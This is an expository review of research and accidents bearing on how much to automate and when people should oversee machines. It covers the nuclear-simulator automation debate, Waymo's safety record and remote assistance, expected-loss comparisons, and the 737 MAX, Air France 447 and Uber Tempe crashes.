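Endsley disagreed with Wickens here because many real automation failures look like the one in the simulator. The stuck valve also kept the automated procedure from moving to its next step, so the automation did stop being useful. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson used three aviation incidents to argue that researchers define failure too narrowly. They wanted experiments to cover systemic failures as well as the sudden loss of a function, such as when a bad sensor leads working software to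 do the wrong thing. According to their reply, none of the 15 commentaries on the article defended the field's usual way of staging failures.

Both sides have a point. The simulator result is relevant to a common kind of emergency, in which the plant malfunctions and the automation can't continue. It provides little evidence about crews whose computer recommends the wrong step with high confidence, which is where automation bias is the main worry.

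The measure of situation awareness is the weakest part of the study. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these with experts' ratings. As Wickens and colleagues pointed out, an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley added that operators questioned after a scenario may have worked out by then what they had missed during it.

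Jamieson and Skraaning answered that no measure of situation awareness has been adequately validated for this kind of work, and that freezing a simulation to question the crew disturbs it. They also noted that the 2014 meta-analysis had itself counted some errors as signs of lost awareness. These are reasons for choosing their measure, but they don't show that it captured what the crews knew from moment to moment. The reported rise in awareness therefore deserves little weight, which leaves open whether awareness rose or fell.

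The operators' own opinions fit the lumberjack effect better. At higher degrees of automation, they rated their cooperation with the system lower and reported more trouble staying in touch with the process. Wickens and colleagues thought these answers deserved more weight because the questions were the most relevant to the dispute. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that people may answer this way simply because they dislike new automation or aren't used to it. Still, licensed operators' reports of losing touch with the process are a warning worth investigating, even if their performance had not yet suffered.

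Eight crews may also be too few to reveal a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that their original test may have been too weak, so they added data from two more scenarios in the same series. They again found no significant effect on response time or task performance. They estimated that this larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting a real effect (its statistical power). That makes a large penalty less likely, although the chance of detecting an effect depends on its size.

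Endsley also objected that every scenario included a stuck valve, so crews could hardly be surprised after the first one. In a real plant, a crew might meet such a failure once in a career. Testing more crews would not have solved this problem. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that they had randomized the order of the conditions, and that crews still differed widely in whether and when they found the solution. Randomizing keeps the order from favouring one degree of automation, but it cannot make a fourth stuck valve as unexpected as the first.

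Finally, the study did not measure routine performance, so Wickens and colleagues were right that it could not show whether gains in normal operation came with worse performance in failures. It could still test the more worrying half of the claim, that people handle failures worse when more is automated, and it found no sign of that.

The underlying disagreement is about what the lumberjack effect claims. Endsley said that problems become more likely as automation increases, but that the likelihood also depends on training, display design and competing tasks. She considered a checklist task with no competing demands a mild case, and cited aircraft accidents as evidence that experienced crews are affected too. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the model as published makes a universal prediction, and that its defenders should either demonstrate the effect in realistic settings or revise the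 model. Endsley's version is easier to believe, but harder to test and less definite as advice for designers. The accidents show that professionals can lose track of what automation is doing, but not how often this happens at each degree of automation, because they exclude the failures that crews handled well.

### Other simulators and a railway

Jamieson and Skraaning's slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe an earlier procedure experiment in which automated procedures improved routine performance. The researchers found no effect on performance during failures, situation awareness or workload. However, the participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone and did not have to use the system.

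In a 2009 study, automation started a simulated reactor from cold and brought it to half power. Operators who had never worked with so much automation stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched the recordings for moments when the operators had lost touch with the process and found 17 probable cases. After experts reviewed these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. But the study did not include a condition with less automation, so it cannot show whether the operators would have done better with it.

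In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson compared three levels of automation that British railway signallers already use. They tested six signallers, all with at least five years' experience at a large signal box in London. In the manual condition, the signallers set every route themselves. With medium automation, trains followed routes the signaller had set up in advance. With high automation, software used the timetable to set routes and settle conflicts between trains.

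Halfway through each half-hour session, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station. The simulator scored how well the trains kept to the timetable. The average score was 75% with manual control, 82% with medium automation and 85% with high automation, though the difference between medium and high was not statistically significant. Two of the six signallers did better with medium automation than with high.

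The signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes. After the platform closed, their ratings rose most with high automation, from 1.8 to 3.7, because they suddenly had to get involved. But their workload was still lower than in the other conditions, and lower than the 4.4 they reported for manual work before the closure. The software kept running the unaffected parts of the network while the signallers dealt with the closed platform.

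This result is encouraging for automation, but it is only a partial test of the lumberjack effect because the track was disrupted while the software kept working. Balfe and colleagues also did not measure situation awareness, and their scores covered the whole half hour, so they could not separate performance before and after the closure. Under high automation, signallers showed signs of being less engaged. They spent about six minutes of each quarter of an hour leaning back and watching, compared with about 20 seconds when they worked manually.

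The signallers also steered the software with "reminders", which are blocks they place on a signal or piece of track so that no route can use it. Reminders are meant for safety, but signallers also use them to stop the software from making choices they disagree with. They spent several times as long placing reminders with high automation as in the other two conditions. In effect, they set limits and let the software work out the rest. This is control over goals, and it let them keep most of the automation's help.

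A more recent experiment, *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), suggests that the form of help matters as well as the amount. In a simulated air traffic control task, one aid highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict and another provided a higher degree of automation. Having both could help when only the higher-degree aid failed. When the highlighting failed too, people were worse at noticing the problem, apparently because they had relied on it to know where to look. A backup display is therefore more useful if the same fault cannot disable both the display and the system it backs up.

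### Varying control as well as automation

The meta-analysis doesn't contradict Shneiderman's claim that a system can have high automation and high human control, though it may seem to, because the experiments didn't test that claim. They varied automation along a single scale, on which more work for the machine means less for the person. The results therefore show what tends to happen when a designer gives the machine more of the work and changes nothing else, but not what would happen if the designer also gave the person better ways to set limits, see what the machine is about to do, or undo it.

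Even the single scale of automation levels can be hard to apply in a large plant. Experts had classified six realistic scenarios from a 1998 simulator study, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check those classifications by counting and timing the activity of interlocks, controllers and other automatic devices. Almost any classification was possible, depending on the formula. They also cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had written fixed levels of automation into their policies. After some experience, several of these airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose the combination of functions that suited the situation.

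A few experiments come closer to testing the effect of control. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets for pilots, who either kept the final decision to release a weapon or left that to the computer as well. Those who kept the decision responded faster on a separate monitoring task. This supports the advice to leave the choice of action to the person, and it shows that people can get a lot of help with information and still control the decision. But the pilots had more control because the computer did less, so the experiment did not vary control separately from the amount of automation.

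Other researchers have measured how much control people feel they have. *Beyond Task Performance* (2025) describes a drilling task that people shared with a robot. Errors fell with each increase in automation, but people rated the experience highest at a moderate level. They felt more in control with some automation than with none, probably because the drill then went where they meant it to go. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (2025), people felt less in control as the degree of automation rose, but in a separate experiment they felt more in control as the automation became more reliable.

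So people don't necessarily feel less in control when more is automated. Their sense of control may depend more on whether the machine does what they intended. Neither experiment shows whether people could have stopped the machine when it went wrong.

None of these experiments varies automation and control independently, but a study in the signalling simulator could. One group of signallers would have automatic route setting with extra controls (reminders and a preview of the software's next decisions), and a second would have the same software without them. Two more groups would set routes by hand, one with equivalent controls and one without. The software would then choose a wrong route without warning, and the manual groups would face an equally serious fault. If the extra controls removed most of the disadvantage of high automation, the result would directly support Shneiderman's claim.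 If signallers with the extra controls noticed the wrong route just as late as those without, the problem would be attention, which more controls cannot fix.

Until someone runs such a test, designers have better evidence that automation helps in routine work than they have about how much it worsens people's performance when it fails. Studies of students on laboratory tasks give reasonably good evidence of this effect, but whether it occurs in trained crews is unsettled. If a person may have to take over a system by hand, it is safer to assume that it does. Designers can then let the machine gather and analyse whatever information it handles reliably, leave the person a real part in choosing actions, and have operators rehearse failures, including ones in which the machine's advice is wrong.

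## When should a machine act without waiting for a person?

Leaving a decision to a person makes sense only if the person can make it in time. An airbag has a few hundredths of a second to inflate, which is why Shneiderman leaves that decision to the machine alone. A bank has days to decide on a mortgage, so a loan officer can check what the software recommends. The hard cases are in between, where a person might react in time but might also get the decision wrong.

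### Comparing the time available with the time needed

A designer can estimate how long a person needs to notice a problem, understand it and act, and compare that with the time left before harm becomes unavoidable. Suppose a driver on a dry road at 100 kilometres an hour comes over a hill and sees a stopped truck 80 metres ahead. The car needs about 50 metres to stop under hard braking, so the driver has 30 metres, or roughly one second, to start braking. An attentive driver who isn't expecting the truck needs about a second and a half. An automatic brake that responds within a few tenths of a second can stop the car in time.

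Reaction times vary from person to person, so the average can be misleading. If operators need 20 seconds on average and have 30, some will still be late, and the designer should count every late response as a failure to act.

If nearly everyone would respond too late, a system that waits for approval will in practice never act in time. The designer can then let the machine act alone or give people more time to respond, for example by making a car drive more slowly where little of the road ahead is visible.

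### Weighing the errors

If a person does have time, the next step is to ask whose mistakes cost more. A miss is a failure to act in a real emergency. A false activation is an action that nobody needed. The expected loss, meaning the average loss per warning over many warnings, is:

**expected loss = r × m × M + (1 − r) × f × C**

The expected harm per warning is rmM + (1 − r)fC, where r is the share of warnings that are real, m is the chance of missing a real one, M is the harm from a miss, f is the chance of acting on a false warning, and C is the harm from doing so. The designer calculates this for the machine acting alone and for the person, and chooses whichever has the lower expected harm.

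In a hypothetical factory, a valve can shut off the gas, and 1 in 100 leak warnings is real. A missed leak costs $1,000,000 on average, and an unneeded shutdown costs $2,000. The machine misses 2% of leaks and shuts off the gas on 10% of false warnings. The operator shuts it off on only 1% of false warnings but misses 20% of leaks, mostly by reacting too late.

- Machine: 0.01 × 0.02 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × 0.10 × $2,000 = about $400 per warning
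- Operator: 0.01 × 0.20 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × 0.01 × $2,000 = about $2,020 per warning

The machine should act in this case. If a shutdown also ruined a batch of medicine, so that an unneeded one cost $50,000, the machine's expected loss would rise to about $5,150 and the operator's to about $2,500, so the operator should decide. With these error rates, the operator should decide when an unneeded shutdown costs more than about $20,000.

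The example also shows why it matters whether someone can undo an error. Staff can turn the gas back on but cannot rescue the batch. If an error is reversible, the harm is mainly the work of undoing it, provided somebody notices in time.

The operator's error rates should come from people doing the real job alongside the machine, because boredom and automation bias may make someone who approves a machine's suggestions all day judge worse than someone working alone. Average error rates can also hide the risk of many failures at once. Ten copies of a program can all make the same mistake on the same day, while ten operators will probably make different ones, and a company might reasonably pay extra to avoid simultaneous failures.

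### Separating failure from harm

In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital reactivated old code, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes before staff stopped the system. The error started the trouble, but the loss grew because nothing interrupted the trades. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use the case to argue that organisations spend too much on preventing failures and too little on containing them. They propose this formula:

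**expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm | failure, automation level) × average severity of harm**

The middle term is the chance that a failure, once it has happened, leads to harm at a given level of automation. The approach is called Bayesian because an organisation could start with a rough estimate of the risk and update it as incidents accumulate.

In one invented example, a lender handles 1,000 loan applications a month. Its software fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With almost no human review, 85% of failures go through, costing $1,275,000 a month. When people review the larger loans, 15% go through, costing $225,000. If the reviewers cost $100,000 a month, the lender still saves $950,000 a month.

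The saving depends on the assumption that reviewers catch 85% of failures, but the example gives no evidence for this. It also leaves out the harm done when reviewers reject good applications, because the formula treats machine failure as the only source of harm.

Srivastava and Sah also assume that the chance of failure doesn't depend on the level of automation, but they acknowledge that this may be wrong. A company might test a fully automatic system more thoroughly, or it might test less because it trusts automation, as they suspect happened at Knight. Another assumption is that every failure that goes through does harm, although many do none. For example, a car may wrongly enter a closed lane that is empty.

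The paper's measure of automation is its weakest part. It is the highest of three scores from 0 to 1: how much authority the machine has, how hard it is to override, and how slowly people detect its failures. A machine that decides for itself scores 1 for authority, so it scores 1 overall, however good its stop button is. The paper's examples don't follow this definition. Knight's fully automatic trading scores 0.9, and a version with stop buttons and human approval of unusual orders scores 0.3. The measure also puts automation and lack of control on a single scale, which Shneiderman objected to.

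The paper calculates from the size of Knight's loss that each software release had about a 98% chance of failure. A single accident cannot establish that figure. The paper leaves real tests to future work and estimates that a good test would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation.

The formula is still a useful reminder to ask how often any automatic system fails and what stops a failure from spreading, but it can't yet be used to calculate the right degree of automation.

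### Blocking an action, taking it, or taking it unless someone objects

A designer who lets a machine act without waiting for a person can choose among three designs, and a false activation has a different effect in each.

| Design | What the machine does | Effect of a false activation |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Blocks an action while a condition holds | Somebody cannot do something they need to do |
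| Protection system | Acts by itself when readings cross a limit | The machine takes an unneeded action |
| Veto design | Announces an action and takes it unless a person objects | The machine takes an unneeded action if nobody objects in time |

Preventing an action can be dangerous, even though interlocks seem the safest of these because they only prevent things. Jets have an interlock on their thrust reversers because a reverser that opens in flight can bring down the plane. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus landed in Warsaw on a wet runway in a shifting wind, and its weight did not settle on both main wheels at once, so the software treated the plane as still flying and blocked the reversers and other brakes for about nine seconds. The plane ran off the end of the runway, and two people died.

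A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts down the chain reaction and starts emergency cooling when readings cross set limits. German rules require a plant to cope with the accidents it was built to withstand for 30 minutes before an operator has to act. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to cool itself for 72 hours without operator action. Automating the urgent steps gives the staff time to work out what is happening.

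Early human intervention can make an accident worse. When the accident at Three Mile Island began in 1979, emergency cooling pumps started automatically within minutes. The operators mistakenly thought the system held too much water and cut back the flow, and part of the core melted.

Reactor designers limit false shutdowns by requiring more than one sensor to detect a problem. Suppose a reactor has four sensors, and each has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. If any one of them could shut down the reactor, the chance of a false shutdown would be about 4%. If two alarms are required, it falls to about 0.06%. The chance of missing a real emergency also stays tiny, because at least three of the four sensors would have to fail. These figures assume that the sensors fail independently, which they wouldn't if they shared a power supply or a design mistake.

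False activations have also become rarer. Around 1980, a typical American reactor shut down unexpectedly several times a year, often for faults that did not threaten the core. A typical reactor now has fewer than one unexpected shutdown a year.

Aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system that relies on the pilots to act. When two planes get too close, their computers exchange signals to coordinate opposite instructions, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots then have a few seconds to respond.

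On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on a collision course near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller, who was working alone, noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the planes' collision-avoidance systems issued instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The cargo crew followed their system, but the Russian crew followed the controller, so both planes descended. They collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

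The automatic advice was correct, and either crew could have followed it in time. The danger came from having two authorities and no clear rule about which one to follow. German investigators found that the rules of the time were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now require pilots to follow the system even if a controller says otherwise. Srivastava and Sah's formula does not account for an accident like this one, because the machine did not fail.

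In 2014 the US Air Force began installing automatic ground-collision avoidance in its F-16 fighter jets. The software continually calculates the path the jet would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a terrain map. It takes the controls when the path is about to touch the ground and returns them to the pilot once the jet is safe.

Earlier F-16s had only a ground-collision warning, which cannot help a pilot who has passed out. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the jet dived towards the desert while an instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The jet's automatic ground-collision avoidance system pulled it up. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer credited the system with saving more than ten pilots.

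An unneeded pull-up could also be dangerous, and pilots would distrust a system that kept interrupting them. The engineers therefore ranked doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way above avoiding collisions. The system waits until almost the last moment, so unneeded pull-ups are rare, but it will fail to prevent some crashes. A full comparison would also need the rate of unneeded pull-ups, which are harder to count than saved pilots.

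A veto gives someone control only if they have time to use it. The pilot can override the system, which formally makes it a veto design, but nobody can consider an objection in the last second before impact. The pilot's real choice is whether to pull up earlier. If the pilot doesn't, the system works as a protection system.

### Driverless cars

Reactor safety systems and ground-collision systems each respond to one well-defined danger, but a driverless car has to respond to everything on the road. It often has only a second or two to react, so a remote operator could not approve each manoeuvre. Whether it should drive without human approval therefore depends mainly on how its mistakes compare with those of human drivers.

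Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That is 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers, or about 180 injury crashes over the whole distance instead of about 1,020. The company also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, and 93% fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and excludes only those in which the Waymo car touched nothing or was parked in a valid space.

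The crash rate for human drivers comes from police reports and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. They also raised the human rate because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The comparison for crashes in which an airbag inflated also shows an 82% reduction, with no such adjustment.

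The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Because companies had to report even trivial scrapes, the researchers first judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Counting only those crashes, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

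IIHS also warned that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies don't have to report how many miles their cars drive, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. The good results therefore provide little evidence about other companies' cars.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned in an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the miles come from earlier versions. He also thinks such cars will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and distracted ones, so the safety gap between Waymo and a sober, attentive driver is probably smaller. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to measure that gap.

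The record is also too short to judge deaths separately. American drivers have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so even 271 million miles would produce only about three on average. The comparison also covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few miles on freeways.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department said similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrections. The department will lift the ban when Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

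Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide and said nobody had been hurt and nothing hit. By the end of the month it had also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

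The good crash record is compatible with the ban because the record comes from city streets, and the ban concerns a repeated error on freeways, where people may be working on foot. It helps here to separate failure from harm, as Srivastava and Sah suggest. The cars failed several times without hurting anyone, but that may have been luck, and every car with the same software could repeat the mistake. Banning the cars only from freeways was sensible because it left them running where the evidence for them is strong.

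### What remote staff do

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote staff answer questions that a driverless car sends when it meets something unusual. The car can reject the answer, and the staff don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. A signal took about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and staff in the United States, and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad.

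Some of Waymo's American staff can remotely move a stopped car forward at 2 miles an hour to clear a traffic lane. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo said they had never done this outside training.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the senator asked refused to say how often remote staff help their self-driving cars. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how much of the safety record depends on people. The report also describes a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car wrong information, which it could have rejected.

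Slow connections would be a serious danger if a person were steering the car remotely. They matter less than the report suggests if the car brakes and swerves by itself and requests help only when it has time to wait. But waiting can also cause problems, as it did during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

The outage switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that their requests piled up faster than staff could answer them. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

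Any system with a human in the loop can receive more requests than its staff can answer. If 70 people each need half a minute per request, they can handle 140 requests a minute, and beyond that the queue grows. The same cautious rule works well when one car needs help and badly when hundreds need it for the same reason. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis blocked one another, which is hard to sort out when remote staff treat each car separately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of stopped cars could be in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire.

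Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power outages so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. This in effect moved some decisions from people to the cars, because the delay from checking with a person had become worse than the risk the check was meant to reduce. Stopping to ask is a good default only where it is safe to stop and someone is free to answer.

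### A matrix for business decisions

Most companies have no crash statistics to help them decide what to automate. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026), from the MIT Center for Information Systems Research, offers them a simpler guide. It sorts decisions by risk (how bad a mistake would be and how hard to reverse) and by ambiguity (how much room the data leave for more than one reasonable answer). Its examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company with more than fifty AI agents.

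| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | Routine: automate, and have a person watch for patterns. Example: selecting customers for a marketing campaign | Consequential: set firm limits, and have people handle exceptions. Example: upgrading a customer's plan |
| High ambiguity | Exploratory: let staff experiment with AI. Example: drafting campaign ideas | Strategic: a person leads and AI supplies analysis. Example: balancing demand and capacity in the network |

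Under the matrix, high risk doesn't always call for human approval. One NZ lets agents carry out some well-defined customer requests because having a person answer each one would slow the service without necessarily improving it. It introduces agents gradually to small groups of customers and requires that they never get a price wrong. Because that rule is exact, software can enforce it by checking each price before a customer sees it. Each agent also has a named manager who answers for its results, much as in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition.

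The evidence behind the matrix is thin. It comes from about 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, and the examples all come from one company. Interviews can reveal how executives divide decisions, but not whether dividing them this way leads to fewer mistakes. Sebastian and colleagues predict that companies that divide decisions well will move faster and reduce risk, but they don't compare companies that use the matrix with companies that don't.

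The matrix also leaves out time. It assigns ambiguous, high-risk decisions to a person, even when a decision has to be made within two seconds, which is too fast for anyone. It also treats risk as a property of the decision alone, although the case for automating depends on how often the machine and the person get that decision wrong, too. One NZ has been letting its network agents do more by themselves, even though it uses the network as its example of a decision that people should lead. To decide how far to go, the company would need to know how often the agents and the engineers make mistakes and how much harm each mistake does, which the matrix doesn't record.

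## What have aircraft and car crashes shown about human oversight?

Companies often have no records for comparing their staff's mistakes with a machine's, but accident investigators reconstruct, sometimes to a tenth of a second, what the machine did, what the person in charge could see and how long that person had to act. In the accidents below, the person in charge variously lacked information, time, skill, authority or attention.

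### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. When the angle seemed too high, MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

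MCAS, which automatically pushed the plane's nose down, used only one of the two angle-of-attack sensors on each flight. On the Lion Air plane, that sensor was faulty and read about 21 degrees too high, according to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators. The pilots could reverse each push with a thumb switch, but MCAS started again five seconds after they released it. It pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept correcting it, then handed over to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the plane dived.

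The pilots' manual did not mention MCAS. AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) reported that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly if it malfunctioned. Boeing expected any crew to recognise the symptoms as a runaway stabilizer, a known fault, and to turn off the stabilizer's electric motor with two switches. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would start to react within about four seconds. But investigators for the US Congress reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and judged the outcome catastrophic.

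The real crew also had to deal with a false stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had not included these in its simulator tests of how pilots would respond.

Another crew had flown the same plane with the same fault the evening before. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them turn off the motor, and they flew on to Jakarta. They then filed an incomplete report, so mechanics did not fix the fault. Pilots therefore had the authority to stop MCAS, and at least one crew had the skill. The next crew mainly lacked information about the software and about what had happened the night before.

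The Ethiopian crew knew more, because Boeing had told airlines about the switches after the first crash. They turned off the motor, but by then the plane was flying so fast that they could not turn the hand wheel that moves the stabilizer. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The plane crashed less than four minutes after the first push.

Ethiopian investigators attributed the accident to MCAS. American and French investigators agreed about the software but thought the report should have included more about the crew, who had left the engines at takeoff power. The criticism is fair, since the high speed made the wheel so hard to turn. But the crew were handling several false alarms at once, and the wheel was of little use if nobody was strong enough to turn it.

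Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the control column. Pilot training now covers MCAS. With these changes, pilots know more about the system and have more authority over it, and they are less likely to need to intervene.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and the less experienced of the two copilots was flying. Then ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

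*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes how control passed from the automation to the pilots. The speed readings suddenly disagreed, so the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, and an alarm sounded. The flight controls switched to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the plane. The cockpit display listed these consequences one after another, but no message indicated that the airspeed readings were unreliable.

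The plane was still flying normally and needed only small corrections, but the startled copilot pulled the nose up far too strongly for that altitude. The plane climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but he kept pulling it up, and neither copilot mentioned the warning.

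BEA suggested several reasons why they misread the situation:

- An altitude alarm had sounded for 34 of those 46 seconds, so they may not have taken in another one.
- The display gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast. The shaking of a stalling plane can give the same impression.
- The guidance bars on the flying pilot's screen disappeared and came back, and for a time they directed him to raise the nose.

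The stall warning then became misleading. The computers rejected the sensor readings when the measured speed fell very low, so the warning stopped while the plane was still deeply stalled. When the copilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, as if he had made things worse.

The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The plane was close to its normal altitude but falling at 10,000 feet a minute, and his two colleagues could not explain what had happened. It hit the sea less than three minutes later.

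The crew had full authority over the plane and more than four minutes to act, but they could realistically have recovered only early on. They lacked clear information and the right kind of practice. Both copilots had trained for stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning, and neither had practised flying by hand at cruising altitude. This is close to what Bainbridge predicted in 1983.

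Their confusion was not unusual. The BEA studied earlier flights on which the airspeed readings had failed in cruise, and almost every crew that heard the stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant. Those crews got through safely because the fault was brief and they had not pulled the plane into a steep climb.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software hit a woman at 39 miles an hour and killed her. She was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator was sitting in the driver's seat to supervise the car.

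According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

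The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so they had programmed it to delay braking for one second while it checked the danger or the operator took over. It did not alert her when that second began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, which was no longer possible. It instead sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had reduced false activations but increased the number of real emergencies the system would miss, and it relied on the operator to catch them.

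For about a third of the time the car was moving, she was looking towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no activity. Her last look down began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash.

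So the operator had the authority and the skill, and enough time if she had been watching. Her attention was missing, and Uber had removed or neglected several things that could have kept it up or made up for its absence:

- **Automatic braking.** Uber turned off Volvo's own emergency braking in self-driving mode because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, it would have avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three.
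- **A second person.** Each car had carried two operators until about five months before the crash. Uber then gave both jobs to one, which let it run more cars.
- **Supervision.** A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they had caught 18 operators using phones. NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings, and Uber had given her a performance award.

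The Uber operator had driven the route 73 times with the software in control, and that kind of experience teaches people they don't need to watch. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning too little monitoring of a machine that rarely fails. When Uber resumed testing, it put a second person back in each car, kept Volvo's automatic braking on, and installed a camera system that alerts operators who look away for several seconds.

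### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest it can take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. That person protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her cases include Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

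The Tempe crash fits the pattern in part. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged only the operator, with negligent homicide, in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some of the blame, since she had been told to watch the road and Uber's rules banned phones. But Uber had made her the only safeguard in a job that people are known to do badly.

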